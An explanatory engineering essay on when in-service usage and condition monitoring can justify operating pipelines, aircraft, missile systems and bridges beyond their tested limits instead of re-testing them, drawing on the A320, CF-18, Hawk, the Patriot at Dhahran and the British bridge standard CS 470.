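# Using in-service monitoring instead of re-testing to justify operation beyond tested limits

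## Tested limits, monitoring and re-testing: the terms of the question

Engineers test a system before people depend on it, but each test covers only a limited range of conditions, such as a number of flights, a maximum pressure, a temperature range or a list of tasks. Years later the system often still works well at those limits, and its owner wants to run it for longer, load it more heavily or put it to a new use. One way to justify this is to re-test the system. Another is to monitor it while it runs, using sensors, records and inspections, and to intervene if it starts to deteriorate. Monitoring is often cheaper and keeps the system in service, but whether it can replace re-testing depends on what it can prove.

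Gas pipelines in the US are a current example. Federal rules sort the land along a pipeline into classes by population density and require a wider safety margin where more people live. When a town grows towards a pipe, the old operating pressure may be too high for the new class. PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator, used to give the operator three options: lower the pressure, lay thicker or stronger pipe, or test the existing pipe at a higher pressure. A rule of January 2026 adds a fourth. According to PHMSA's *2026 Class Change Rule Overview*, an operator whose pipe moves from Class 1 or 2 into Class 3 may keep the existing pressure by committing to stricter integrity management, which in this industry means a continuing cycle of inspection, assessment and repair. The agency calls the older remedies "costly and disruptive", and the U.S. Department of Transportation points out that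 PHMSA has granted special permits on similar lines for more than two decades. The eligibility criteria in the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety Class Location Change Requirements* (2026) still include a pressure test.

Owners in other industries make similar proposals. The operator of Britain's gas-cooled reactors, for example, has kept some of them running with cracked graphite cores under an inspection programme.

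### The tested envelope

The *tested envelope* is the range of loads, lifetimes, environments and tasks over which tests have shown a system to work safely. *Re-testing* means a new test, under controlled conditions, that covers the use the owner now proposes. Repeating the old test does not count, because it would cover only the old use.

Aviation regulators define tested limits unusually clearly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) describes a "limit of validity" for large airliners, which is the number of flights or flight hours up to which tests and analysis support the maintenance programme. No one may fly the aircraft past this limit unless the regulator approves an extension. The limit is meant to prevent small cracks from forming in many neighbouring places and together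 leaving the structure too weak. Each crack is at first too small for ordinary inspection to find reliably. The FAA concedes that a well-maintained aircraft could in theory fly indefinitely, but an ageing aircraft needs new maintenance tasks, and engineers can identify these only from the tests, analysis and experience they already have.

DASA's *Aircraft Structures*, the structural rules of Australia's military aviation regulator, similarly treats its life limit as reflecting "the finite nature" of the fatigue evidence. That evidence does not cover an aircraft one flight past the limit, even though the aircraft is hardly weaker than it was the day before.

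Use can leave the envelope in three ways:

- It can go on longer. Airbus, as Pfingstl, Steinweg and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Potential of Extending Aircraft Service Time Using Load Monitoring*, first set a goal of 48,000 flights for its A320 and later raised it to 60,000.
- It can get harder. An air force buys a transport with a civil certificate and uses it to drop cargo in flight, which puts loads on the structure that the civil rules may not have covered.
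- It can become different, through a new environment, new users or new tasks. A pipeline carries gas at the same pressure as before, but a suburb now surrounds it.

There is strong pressure to keep aircraft in use for longer because, according to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, how long an aircraft flies depends on its usefulness and upkeep cost rather than its original design goal. Some aircraft are both old and used in a new role. The Flight Safety Foundation lists two C-130As, military transports of 1950s design, that lost wings in flight while on firefighting work in California, one in 1994 and one in 2002. Investigators blamed fatigue cracks, but the cracks alone do not show whether long service or the new role did more harm. DASA warns that fatigue can respond sharply to even minor changes in usage, loads and environment, so it expects a detailed, quantitative comparison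 of the old and new uses.

### Usage monitoring, condition monitoring and the safety case

*Usage monitoring* records the demands on a system, such as loads, hours, cycles or tasks. *Condition monitoring* measures the state of the system to find damage or decline. A car's odometer monitors usage, and a mechanic who measures the brake pads monitors condition. Pads can be worn even at low mileage, and measuring them today does not predict how hard the driver will brake next month.

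Condition monitoring can be continuous, through sensors fixed to the system, or periodic, through inspections. Inspectors can bring instruments that would be impractical to install and can open up parts that are normally out of reach. But they usually have to take the system out of service, they cover only a small area chosen in advance, and they learn nothing between visits. Usage varies. Farrar, Dervilis and Worden (2025), in *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring*, use "condition monitoring" mainly for rotating machinery, call permanent sensor networks on working structures "structural health monitoring", and treat out-of-service inspection as a separate discipline. In its broad sense, condition monitoring includes all three.

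DASA requires usage monitoring and condition monitoring separately because they check different design assumptions. Engineers use the usage record to check whether real loads match those assumed in the design, and the condition record to compare real damage with predicted damage. An inspection that finds nothing still counts as data for that comparison. A periodic assessment then uses both records to determine whether the limits still hold. DASA also asks applicants to consider inspecting a sample of aircraft in depth, since routine checks miss some hidden defects. *Introduction to Structural Health Monitoring* gives another reason for keeping both records: condition measurements provide a diagnosis of the present state, while a forecast of remaining life also draws on the history of use.

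An owner puts all this together in a document called the *safety case*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses nearly the same wording for automated vehicles, and *AI Safety Cases* applies the idea to AI systems. The stated use and setting are part of the definition, so a change in either reopens the argument even if the system itself has not changed, as when a suburb is built near the pipeline.

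### What a test can show and what a monitor can show

A full-scale fatigue test ages one aircraft ahead of all the others. Under the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)*, a 2005 standard that a later edition has replaced, engineers subject an instrumented aircraft, flight by flight, to the loads they expect over its life, and add heat where it matters. They must show that widespread cracking does not begin within the design life plus a set margin. Nobody is on board if the structure breaks, and the engineers learn where the fleet is weak before any aircraft in service reaches the same age. The FAA lets airlines fly a new type while its fatigue test is still under way, but only up to half the cycles that the test article has accumulated. If the test article has completed 40,000 cycles, no aircraft in service may exceed 20,000.

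Before engineers apply a test result to the fleet, however, the FAA expects them to correct for differences between the test article and aircraft in service, including loading, materials, geometry, environment and the way the rig holds the structure. A test that simulates decades of flights in a few years also gives corrosion little time to act.

A monitor measures the real system in its actual surroundings, under the loads it meets in service. Its readings stop at the present, so any forecast for next year needs a model of how damage grows, and engineers commonly calibrate such models with tests. The system is also monitored while people are on board or living beside the pipe, so a failure that no one foresaw could harm them.

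### The case for monitoring

Re-testing can be slow and expensive. The FAA advises applicants to allow about four years for extending an airliner's limit, because the application will probably need more full-scale fatigue tests. Some tests also destroy what they test, so they are of no use to the owner of a one-of-a-kind structure.

A better reason is that tests may not reflect real use. Manufacturers base them on assumed missions, loads and environments, and DASA notes that these will not always match what its own forces do with the aircraft. Engineers can discover an error in the assumed loads by measuring the loads in service, but not by repeating the test with the same assumptions.

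A single limit for a whole fleet also throws away life, since some aircraft fly gently and others do not. Airbus raised the A320's goal from 48,000 flights and 60,000 hours to 60,000 flights and 120,000 hours by means of further full-scale tests. Pfingstl and colleagues asked how much life airlines could gain by tracking each aircraft's loads instead. They took flight data on 7,951 A320s, covering 16.6 million flights, estimated the weight and altitude of each flight, and computed a fatigue damage index:

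$$\text{FDI} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of load cycles at stress level $i$, and $N_i$ is the number the metal would survive at that level. In the calculation, an aircraft retires when its index reaches the value that full design loads would have produced by the original goal. Under this rule, the average aircraft flew 79 per cent more flights and 83 per cent more hours than under the original goal. The extra tests had given increases of 85 and 89 per cent.

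This is a rough estimate, as Pfingstl and colleagues admit. They assumed the materials, the skin thickness and the stress at the wing root, neglected bending of the fuselage, and ignored the scatter in fatigue life between nominally identical parts. They offer the result as a reason to reconsider the rule, and do not claim to have calculated the life of any particular aircraft. The index gives a gentle flight less weight than a hard one, so an aircraft with more than 48,000 flights may have suffered no more damage than the original goal allowed for. The tested limit, measured in damage, stays the same, and the airline uses it up more slowly. The method would not justify exceeding that limit. *Health and Usage Monitoring* also says that owners should not use monitoring to make up for deficiencies in the design.

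### Three claims and the proof each one needs

An owner who offers monitoring in place of a test may be claiming that the system is still within its tested limits, that the monitor will find damage before it matters, or that a clean record shows the system is safe. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different proof.

The claim that a system is still inside its envelope rests on usage monitoring, and the A320 index is one example. The owner has to show that the record captures everything that wears the system out. DASA wants the record to cover repeated loads and the location and environment in which the aircraft operates, with valid data from a representative share of flights. It also requires engineers to validate the whole chain, from raw sensor data to processed output, before anyone relies on it. A count of flight hours would fail that standard if salt air were causing the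 damage. If the owner can show that the record is complete and that use stayed within the tested range, no re-test is needed. An owner who plainly intends to operate outside that range can't use this claim.

Condition monitoring can find damage before it matters only if the failure passes through a stage that the monitor can detect, and that stage lasts long enough for someone to act. It is not safe to assume either condition. The FAA describes two patterns of cracking around the fastener holes of a lower skin panel. In one, the cracks grow out from the holes and inspectors find them easily. In the other, the cracks grow in the outer surface between the holes, where inspectors do not easily find them, and the only remedy is to modify the structure.

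A mistaken belief of this sort led to the Aloha Airlines accident of April 1988. According to the FAA, the people responsible for the inspection programme expected cracks in the fuselage skin to link up, open a flap and let the cabin air out safely, making the damage obvious, so they ordered no special inspections for cracks in many places at once. The cracks grew undetected, joined up quickly and destroyed a large section of the fuselage.

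A monitor with a good record elsewhere may not work as well in the new use. Farrar and colleagues describe monitoring methods that work in simulations and well-controlled laboratory experiments but stall on real structures. UC San Diego's list of axioms for structural health monitoring includes one cause: without intelligent processing, a measurement that is more sensitive to damage is also more sensitive to changes in operating and environmental conditions. The monitor, like the system, has been tested only within certain limits, and an owner who moves the system into a new environment may take both beyond them.

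A clean record is statistical evidence that a system is safe. Its strength depends on how much operation the record covers, whether anyone would have noticed trouble, and whether the future will resemble the past. Ageing undermines that last condition. The FAA explains that a metal structure's strength stays almost unchanged through the long period in which cracks are only beginning, then falls as they grow. A fleet can therefore keep a clean record until many of its aircraft weaken together. Harder or different use also weakens the inference, because the record covers only the old use. American aviation law gives service experience a supporting role. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires anyone who wants to extend an airliner's limit to provide test evidence and analysis "at a minimum", along with any available service experience.

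## Measuring whether use has gone past what was tested

To show that a system is still within its tested limits, its owner needs a measure that applies to both the test and the use. Flight hours are a poor measure for aircraft because an hour of hard turns with full fuel tanks does far more damage to a fighter's wing than an hour of level cruising. Engineers therefore calculate the fatigue damage from flying and compare the total with the damage that a test airframe survived.

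### From flying to fatigue damage

The measurement starts with a *load spectrum*, a tally of how often the structure meets each level of load. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) has collected one since 1954 with a simple instrument called a fatigue meter. It sits near the aircraft's centre of gravity and counts how often the acceleration at right angles to the wings passes each of several preset levels. After the flight the captain adds details such as the aircraft's mass, the number of landings and the stores carried, and a formula converts the data into the share of the permitted life that the flight used. In 1998 two-thirds of the RAF's active fleets still relied on the meter, according to NATO's *Exploitation of Structural Loads/Health Data for Reduced Life Cycle Costs*, the proceedings of a meeting held that year.

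The method works because most fatigue-critical parts lie around the wing attachment and centre fuselage, where the stress largely follows this acceleration. But the meter does not count cabin pressurisations or airbrake movements, and it gives little information about the tail or outer wing. It also does not record when in the flight a load occurred, so the formula assumes the aircraft's mass halfway through the flight, although the same turn does more damage soon after take-off, when the aircraft is heavier. The RAF judged that the over- and underestimates roughly cancelled out over time at most of the monitored places.

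Engineers commonly add up damage from loads of different sizes with *Miner's rule*, the sum used to calculate the A320 damage index. If a part would survive $N$ cycles at a given stress, each cycle at that stress uses up $1/N$ of its life, and the rule predicts failure when the total reaches 1. Suppose a part can survive 100,000 small cycles or 10,000 large ones, and has gone through 20,000 small and 5,000 large. Its damage is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the large cycles did five-sevenths of that damage although they were a fifth of the cycles.

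Fatigue damage rises so steeply with load that small measuring errors can cause large errors in estimated life. Engineers who track Canada's F/A-18 fighters reported at the NATO meeting that a 15 per cent difference in measured strain can mean a 50 per cent difference in fatigue life. If a 15 per cent rise in load halves the life, life falls with roughly the fifth power of the load.

### The scatter factor

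Even a perfect tally would not be enough, because two airframes built to the same drawings and flown in the same way do not crack at the same time. A full-scale fatigue test usually has only one airframe to work with, and that one may happen to be unusually good. Engineers allow for this by dividing the test life by a *scatter factor*:

$$\text{permitted life} = \frac{\text{test life}}{\text{scatter factor}}$$

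The Tornado, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany and Italy developed together, had a goal of 4,000 flight hours and a scatter factor of 4, so its engineers planned a test of 16,000 simulated hours, which they later extended. Osborne's *Germany Stretches Tornado Airframe Life Through ‘Extensive’ Program* describes a later German upgrade that takes 85 aircraft to 8,000 flight hours. With the same scatter factor and the original test severity, that would correspond to 32,000 simulated hours, though lighter measured loads or new parts could reduce that number.

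The size of the factor is partly convention. British designers have used 3⅓ for major fatigue tests. French military rules set 5 for critical parts that can't be inspected, on aircraft without load monitoring. The US Air Force wants the test life to be at least twice the projected use, and also relies on crack-growth calculations and inspections.

The French rule suggests an argument for monitoring, because part of the factor covers uncertainty about how each aircraft will fly, and a good usage record reduces that uncertainty. Participants in the NATO meeting thought that authorities should review the factors once designers build monitoring into new aircraft. The incentive is large, since British studies had found that each 1 per cent of a fleet's fatigue life can cost more than £100 million. But usage monitoring cannot justify removing the whole factor, because part of it allows for differences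 between airframes, and a strong airframe and a weak one that fly the same missions produce the same load record.

### Equivalent hours

Suppose a test supports 4,000 permitted hours at the tested severity. An aircraft that flies at 0.6 of that severity reaches the permitted damage after 4,000 / 0.6, or about 6,670 hours. One that flies at 1.5 times the severity reaches it after about 2,670 hours.

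At 5,000 hours, the gently flown aircraft has passed its nominal life but has taken only as much damage as 3,000 hours at the tested severity would have caused, so its owner can use the existing test to justify flying it further. The other aircraft exceeds the permitted damage with more than 1,300 hours of its nominal life left. A limit based on hours alone would retire the first aircraft too early and the second too late.

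The US Air Force's *Methodology for Determination of Equivalent Flight Hours* (2009) formalises this. An aircraft's *equivalent flight hours* are its actual hours adjusted for how severely it flew, and its severity factor is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{severity factor} = \frac{\text{equivalent flight hours}}{\text{actual flight hours}}$$

The method calculates how a crack would grow under the aircraft's recorded loads, then finds how many hours of a reference loading would produce a crack of the same length. In the Air Force's worked example, an aircraft has flown 5,000 hours and its calculated crack is 0.2 inches long. A crack would take about 7,500 hours to reach that length under the loads of the full-scale test, which gives a severity factor of 1.5, but only about 3,750 hours under the fleet's current standard usage, which gives a factor of 0.75.

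So the aircraft's usage is mild compared with the fleet's but severe compared with the test. A maintenance planner needs the comparison with current usage, but the claim that an aircraft remains within tested limits depends on the comparison with the test. If the air force plans to retire this aircraft at 8,000 hours and keeps flying it the same way, it will accumulate 12,000 equivalent hours, which at a factor of 2 requires at least 24,000 hours of testing. The US Air Force warns that if many points on a major component show a factor well above 1 against the test, another full-scale test may be necessary.

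Engineers calculate a separate severity factor for each critical location on an aircraft, because the same flying can wear some parts more than others. Short flights, for example, may wear a transport's landing gear and pressure cabin much more than its wings. The RAF typically monitors six or eight of these locations on a mature fleet.

### Where the conversion breaks down

Equivalent hours measure only damage from loads, so they miss corrosion, which continues while the aircraft is parked. The US Air Force's *Aircraft Structure Service Life Extension Program (SLEP) Planning, Development, and Implementation* (2016) therefore has planners state the extra years separately from the extra flights and hours. An aircraft that flies rarely and under light loads may be well within its fatigue limit but too old for the existing evidence on corrosion to cover it.

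A modified part, such as a stiffer bracket, can shift load on to its neighbours, and then the old test result no longer applies to any of them. If the rig never applied a certain kind of load, there is no test damage to compare with the damage that load causes in service. When cracks appear in service where neither the test nor the analysis predicted them, perhaps where inspection cannot reliably find them, engineers have been tracking damage at the wrong locations. The US Air Force asks its structures teams whether damage found in service agrees with the tests and analysis. It also asks about new missions, extra weight, new stores and how well the teams know the usage of each aircraft.

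It offers no formula for turning the answers into a decision. A new full-scale test can add five to seven years or more and cost $50 million or more, and unexpected failures during the test increase both. Skipping the test could expose the fleet to unanticipated safety problems. In some of the Air Force's scenarios, analysis alone is enough, but as of 2016 it was not enough for composite structures, such as those made of carbon fibre. Engineers had not yet validated methods for calculating the service life of these structures or for allowing for differences in load and environment, so the evidence had to come from tests over two lifetimes.

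### The CF-18: when Canada's use no longer matched the test

Canada ordered 138 F/A-18s for delivery from 1982. According to *CF-18 wing full-scale fatigue testing and structural certification* (Dabayeh, Yeung and Londei, 2003), the manufacturer had designed the aircraft for 6,000 hours of severe US Navy use and confirmed that life with full-scale tests. Canada also had an onboard recording system and strain sensors at seven places on each aircraft, so it was better equipped than most owners to measure how far its use differed from what had been tested.

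The measurements soon showed that Canadian flying was harsher than the designers had assumed. In 1987 the air force began using them to change how it flew and so reduce the damage. Each aircraft had a damage index on which 1 represented 6,000 hours of design use, so flying at design severity would add about 0.167 per 1,000 hours. The air force set a target of 0.111 per 1,000 hours, and in 1996 lowered it to 0.090. Pilots could reduce damage by, for example, delaying hard manoeuvres until the external fuel tanks were empty. Squadrons that had been well above the old target met the new one within a year, and the engineers expected the programme to add at least 12 years to the life of the fleet. The squadrons with low damage rates were no less ready for operations.

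The index itself was less solid than it looked, as the Canadian engineers explained at the NATO meeting:

- The manufacturer had not calibrated the strain sensors individually, and readings at the wing root differed from nominal values by up to 35 per cent.
- The system sampled strain ten times a second. That is fast enough for manoeuvres but not for buffet, the rapid shaking that disturbed air causes in the tail and outer wing. Ignoring such loads could understate fatigue by a factor of up to 20.
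- After only 10 hours of operation, one aircraft's recorder logged false strains twice as high as the design maximum. The software accepted them, and the calculation stopped adding damage for that aircraft altogether, which delayed maintenance it needed.

The last error is surprising, since a huge load should increase the damage. It probably arose because a severe pull can leave the metal around a hole in compression, which slows later cracking. Miner's rule in its simple form ignores the order of loads, but the Canadian method allowed for local yielding around holes, so a false spike could have made the calculation include a protective effect that never occurred. The engineers later capped strains at the design maximum and recalculated the fleet's history.

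Even with cleaner data, Canada's use still differed from the use in the Navy test, and the production aircraft carried structural modifications that the manufacturer had made after that test. Dabayeh and colleagues cite these two differences as the reason Canada and Australia jointly ran more full-scale tests. The new tests used loads based on how the aircraft were actually flown. Engineers also used the tests to improve the monitoring, by developing formulas that estimate wing loads from flight data and a database of buffet damage that the sensors had been too slow to record.

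### When the old test was enough, and when it was not

A review of one Aero 45, a Czechoslovak light twin-engined aircraft, had the opposite outcome. Engineers examined the aircraft's service history, drew up a new spectrum of its flight loads and applied this to the results of a full-scale fatigue test. They proposed raising its limit from 3,000 to 4,600 hours, and the civil aviation authority agreed.

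To supplement the recalculated life, the engineers added eddy-current and dye-penetrant inspections of the known critical area, the steel lugs that attach the lower main spar of the wing. They set the inspection intervals by calculating how fast a crack would grow. The extension thus rested on a relevant test (which Canada had lacked), a load record for the individual aircraft and knowledge of where to inspect.

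Australia bought 33 Hawk Mk 127 jet trainers, the first of which entered service in 2000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had extensive fatigue data on earlier Hawks, but the new version was 60 centimetres longer and 20 per cent heavier, and Australia planned its own flight profiles. The purchase contract therefore included a new full-scale test, according to Aerospace Testing International. In a Melbourne laboratory, 83 hydraulic jacks loaded a complete airframe from February 2006 until June 2020. The test reached 50,000 simulated hours, which, with a scatter factor of 5, clears the fleet for 10,000 flying hours.

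The Hawk fatigue test took 14 years, but the fleet did not have to wait for it to finish. The aircraft began with an interim clearance of 3,000 hours, and the test first had to support that figure before the most-used aircraft reached it. By mid-2014 the laboratory, DST, had completed 30,000 test hours, enough for 6,000 flying hours at the same factor of five. Australian Defence Magazine's *DST completes Hawk fatigue test program* reported that the average airframe had flown only about 3,000 hours when the test finished. Even a slow test can be a workable alternative to monitoring if it starts early and stays well ahead of the fleet, but an owner who first considers testing when the limit is near does not have that option.

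Re-testing can also be done on a much smaller scale. Finland flew older Hawks and until 2017 did not know how long their tailplanes would last under Finnish conditions. *Hawk Mk 51/51A/66 Tailplane Full-Scale Fatigue Tests*, by Laakso, Kettunen and Lähteenmäki, describes a rig test of two tailplanes that had already flown 4,000 hours. The rig applied manoeuvre and buffet loads together, using a spectrum based on strains recorded by usage monitoring in Finnish service. The aim was another 2,000 flying hours, which required 10,000 hours of testing at a scatter factor of 5.

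### The Patriot at Dhahran: hours without a conversion

All these fleets had a rule that connected use with damage before anyone proposed operating them beyond tested limits. Software usually has no such rule. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Army Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, traced the failure to an error that grew the longer the system ran.

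The Army designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. It was meant to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews kept batteries in fixed positions to defend against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran ran for over 100 hours without a break.

The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second, and had to convert the count to predict where a target would appear next. A tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion was slightly wrong. The error grew in proportion to the time since the computer had last started, by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The radar used the result to set its *range gate*, the small region of sky in which it looked for the target. GAO calculated how far the gate would move:

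| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift also grew in proportion to the target's speed, so the effects of the two departures from the intended use multiplied. If "a few hours" means five, running for 100 hours against a target two and a half times as fast produced about 50 times the original shift. Someone who judged the longer running and the faster target separately would have underestimated their combined effect.

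Field data had revealed the problem two weeks earlier. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift of the range gate after eight hours. Its officials knew that the system would lose a Scud at 50 per cent. Since the shift grew steadily with time, it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, but according to GAO the Army never used the data to work this out.

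Officials regarded the Israeli experience as unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems continuously for eight hours or more. They still released a correction on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

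According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), drawing on Army documents, reported that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but that the Army did not install it in the battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts can be correct if the tape was in transit within the country between those dates.

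The monitoring in Israel found the fault in time, and the data were good enough to set a limit. But the Army had not asked beforehand how accuracy depended on running time, so the crews had no figure to check their hours against. The Patriot's designers had expected running times to stay short, just as the designers of an AI agent may expect its tasks to be short. A limit on running hours, like the flight-hour limit on an aircraft, would have prompted someone to ask for evidence at 21 hours, or at 50. By September 1991 the Army had run an endurance test to find out whether long running caused any other faults.

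## Deciding whether the failure would give warning

The Patriot's clock error grew for hours before it became dangerous, so a crew that knew the safe running time could have restarted the computer. Other systems look sound until they break. An owner has to work out which kind of failure to expect before relying on condition monitoring.

### Warning time

*Warning time* is the time between the moment when someone could first detect a fault and the moment when the fault causes harm. It has to cover the wait for the next inspection as well as the response:

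$$\text{inspection interval} + \text{response time} \le \text{warning time}$$

Suppose inspectors could detect a crack in a bridge eight weeks before the bridge fails, and the owner needs two weeks to install props or close the road. In the worst case the crack becomes detectable just after an inspection, so the next inspection must follow within six weeks, which gives inspectors one chance to find the crack in time. Because the chance that a single inspection finds a fault (its detection probability) is below 100 per cent, a cautious owner might want two inspections in those six weeks, or one every three weeks.

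The warning time depends on the fault, the instrument and how the structure is used. Strain gauges may detect that a beam has lost stiffness before anyone can see a crack, which gives the owner longer to respond. Heavier loads make cracks grow faster, so a warning time measured under the old use may be too optimistic for the new one.

### The British test for weak bridges

Highways England's *Management of sub-standard highway structures* (CS 470, 2020) gives British road engineers an unusually clear test of when monitoring is acceptable. It covers bridges, retaining walls and other road structures that fall short of the required strength. Engineers usually find the shortfall by calculation, so a sub-standard bridge may have carried traffic for decades and be in no immediate danger. The limit is calculated rather than tested, but the owner likewise proposes to keep using the structure and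 monitor it until someone can strengthen or replace it.

By default the owner has to reduce the load, with a weight limit, lane closures, props, a temporary bridge or full closure. If the bridge poses an immediate risk, the owner must do this urgently. Monitoring is an alternative only if the approving authority agrees that the structure meets all of these criteria:

- It shows no significant distress, and hidden distress, deterioration or weakness is unlikely. Old or minor damage that does not affect safety is acceptable.
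- It is likely to fail gradually, from local signs such as cracks to more extensive damage and only then to collapse, and engineers can predict how it will fail with reasonable certainty.
- Monitoring it will be meaningful and effective.

The authority may also accept monitoring for sound bridges with spans under about five metres, if the consequences of failure would be low.

Hidden distress is hard to rule out because cracks and corrosion can lie between adjacent beams, under the road surface, or inside the joints where one span rests on another. Cosmetic repairs can also cover faults in old masonry arches. Highways England also asks engineers to work out why a bridge that fails its strength calculation shows no sign of trouble. The calculation may have been too cautious or may have left out reserves of strength. But the bridge may have carried only light traffic, in which case its good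 condition is little evidence that it can carry a heavy lorry.

Whether a failure is gradual depends largely on how the structure carries its load. A reinforced concrete slab that is too weak in bending usually cracks and sags well before it collapses, so it is a typical candidate for monitoring, especially if it runs continuously over its supports. A bridge with one weak part is another, provided that inspectors could see the part fail and the rest of the bridge would keep most of its strength until someone acted. Monitoring does not normally suit a bridge that would collapse as soon as a part failed in shear, tension or buckling, or its reinforcement lost its anchorage. For narrow concrete bridges that are weak in shear, Highways England rules out monitoring if the bridge can carry less than 55 per cent of the required traffic load. Between 55 and 66 per cent, inspectors must be able to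 see diagonal cracks, and the bridge must contain enough shear reinforcement to carry significantly more than the load at which the cracks appear.

Even weakness in bending does not guarantee a warning. Engineers have to compare the load at which the concrete first cracks with the load at which the bridge fails, because warning signs appear between the two. In rare cases the failure load is lower, and the bridge would collapse before it cracked. The number of lanes also matters. The heaviest loads on a bridge with several lanes usually increase gradually as local traffic changes, while one vehicle can load a single-lane bridge far beyond anything it has carried before.

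Monitoring works only if it uses the right instrument in the right place. A span that is weak in the middle may first show movement at its supports, because stiffness there has been relieving the middle. Visual inspection can be enough if distress would increase visibly over at least several weeks. If collapse could quickly follow the first visible signs, engineers need to inspect more often or install instruments, sometimes with continuous recording and automatic alarms. Highways England advises particular caution about relying on monitoring alone if failure under heavy traffic would be sudden.

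### What the monitoring specification must contain

An owner who chooses monitoring has to write a specification for it. The engineers must first state the location, nature, degree and cause of the weakness, since a generic word such as "shear" is not enough. They then list what they will measure, how accurately and how often, and explain how each quantity relates to the way they expect the structure to fail.

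The specification also sets trigger levels, sometimes coded red, amber and green, and the action for each. It has to name the people responsible for each decision and give their telephone numbers. An emergency plan lists out-of-hours contacts or deputies and the senior managers to alert. These details make the response faster, which matters as much as getting the alarm earlier.

A sample form in CS 470 records the process for an imaginary bridge. A first assessment rates the bridge at 18 tonnes and a more refined one at 26, still below what it needs. Monitoring begins in February 2007. By November 2008 the readings have exceeded the trigger levels, so a month later the owner imposes a 26-tonne weight limit, keeps monitoring and moves the bridge up the list for strengthening. The strengthening is complete by June 2010. In this example, the owner uses monitoring to decide when to stop allowing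 the original traffic, but monitoring does not make the bridge safe for that traffic.

Highways England limits the planned duration of monitoring to two years. After that, the owner must formally review the arrangement and may continue it only with formal agreement. Any change in the structure's condition or use also triggers a review. These rules exist because "monitoring by itself does not prevent damage from occurring", and the chance of damage increases the longer monitoring continues, particularly on busy routes.

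The agency, now called National Highways, published a new edition in March 2026, *Management of sub-standard highway structures* (2026). Its published history lists corrections to one flowchart and to clauses on record-keeping and on identifying immediate risks, but no changes to the clauses on monitoring.

### How owners applied the earlier advice

CS 470 descends from BA 79, a 1998 advice note. For *Technical Audit of BA79*, Walker's (2003) teams visited trunk-road and local authorities to check how bridge owners were using the note. They examined the records of 444 structures and analysed 402. Of those still too weak for normal traffic, owners managed 22 per cent strictly according to BA 79 and 41 per cent in its spirit. For the remaining 37 per cent, the auditors found neither the BA 79 form nor evidence of any interim measure.

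Some of that 37 per cent may reflect missing paperwork, since the auditors had only a day or two at most offices. But owners took part voluntarily, and Walker expected those without a system to be less likely to volunteer.

Of the 112 structures that owners managed by monitoring alone, the auditors judged 89 suitable for it and 19 unsuitable, with four unclear. The monitoring was weaker than the choice of structures. For 108 of the 112 it consisted of visual inspection, and inspectors visited 38 per cent of those only once a year or once every two years. Every British highway structure gets a general inspection every two years anyway. If a bridge showed increasing distress for several weeks before failing, an annual visit could easily miss it.

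The auditors found full monitoring specifications at only two organisations. Without one, as Walker points out, inspectors are less likely to know where to look, which readings are acceptable or what to do about a bad one. Basic records were also unreliable. One organisation supplied a list of 171 weak structures, and a check showed that it no longer managed 54 of them, that it had strengthened or replaced another 28, and that the list left out 42 others. In another case, managers refused to keep paying for monitoring that the approving authority had already signed off. Almost everyone considered the two-year limit impossible to keep to, especially local authorities with little money for strengthening. (Even the sample form in CS 470 gives a planned duration of two years beside a finish date three years after the start.)

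Walker concluded that inconsistent use of the advice and poor records were the greatest risk, ahead of the technical quality of the work. Making the advice mandatory seems to have helped. On motorways and trunk roads, where BA 79 was mandatory, owners followed it strictly for 77 per cent of the structures whose latest assessment came after its publication. On local roads, where it was only advice, the auditors found no case of strict compliance in their sample. Walker recommended turning BA 79 into a standard, and CS 470 now makes both the specification and the regular reviews compulsory on the national network. Local authorities still have more freedom. Highland Council's *Management of sub standard structures policy*, for example, follows the principles of CS 470 but adapts them to the council's own roads.

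### Four kinds of failure

The questions in CS 470 apply well beyond bridges. How much monitoring can do depends on which of four kinds of failure the owner expects:

- Gradual and visible failures, such as a slab that cracks and sags, suit monitoring best. The owner needs to inspect often enough, know which change matters and have a response ready.
- Gradual but hidden failures include corrosion inside concrete and cracks too small for inspectors to find. Monitoring works only if an instrument can reach the damage, or if engineers open up the structure to look. Otherwise the owner needs a limit based on tests, and must repair or retire the system before it gets there.
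- Sudden failures, such as buckling, may allow only seconds between the first sign and the collapse. An alarm could record the event but not prevent it, so the owner has to reduce the load, strengthen the system or prove its strength in some other way.
- Some failures appear only under a rare demand, such as an exceptionally heavy lorry on a narrow bridge, or an earthquake in which a reactor's control rods must still go in. Everyday operation does not exercise the weakness, so years of normal readings are weak evidence. Monitoring can track the condition on which the performance depends, but a test or an analysis has to establish what condition is good enough.

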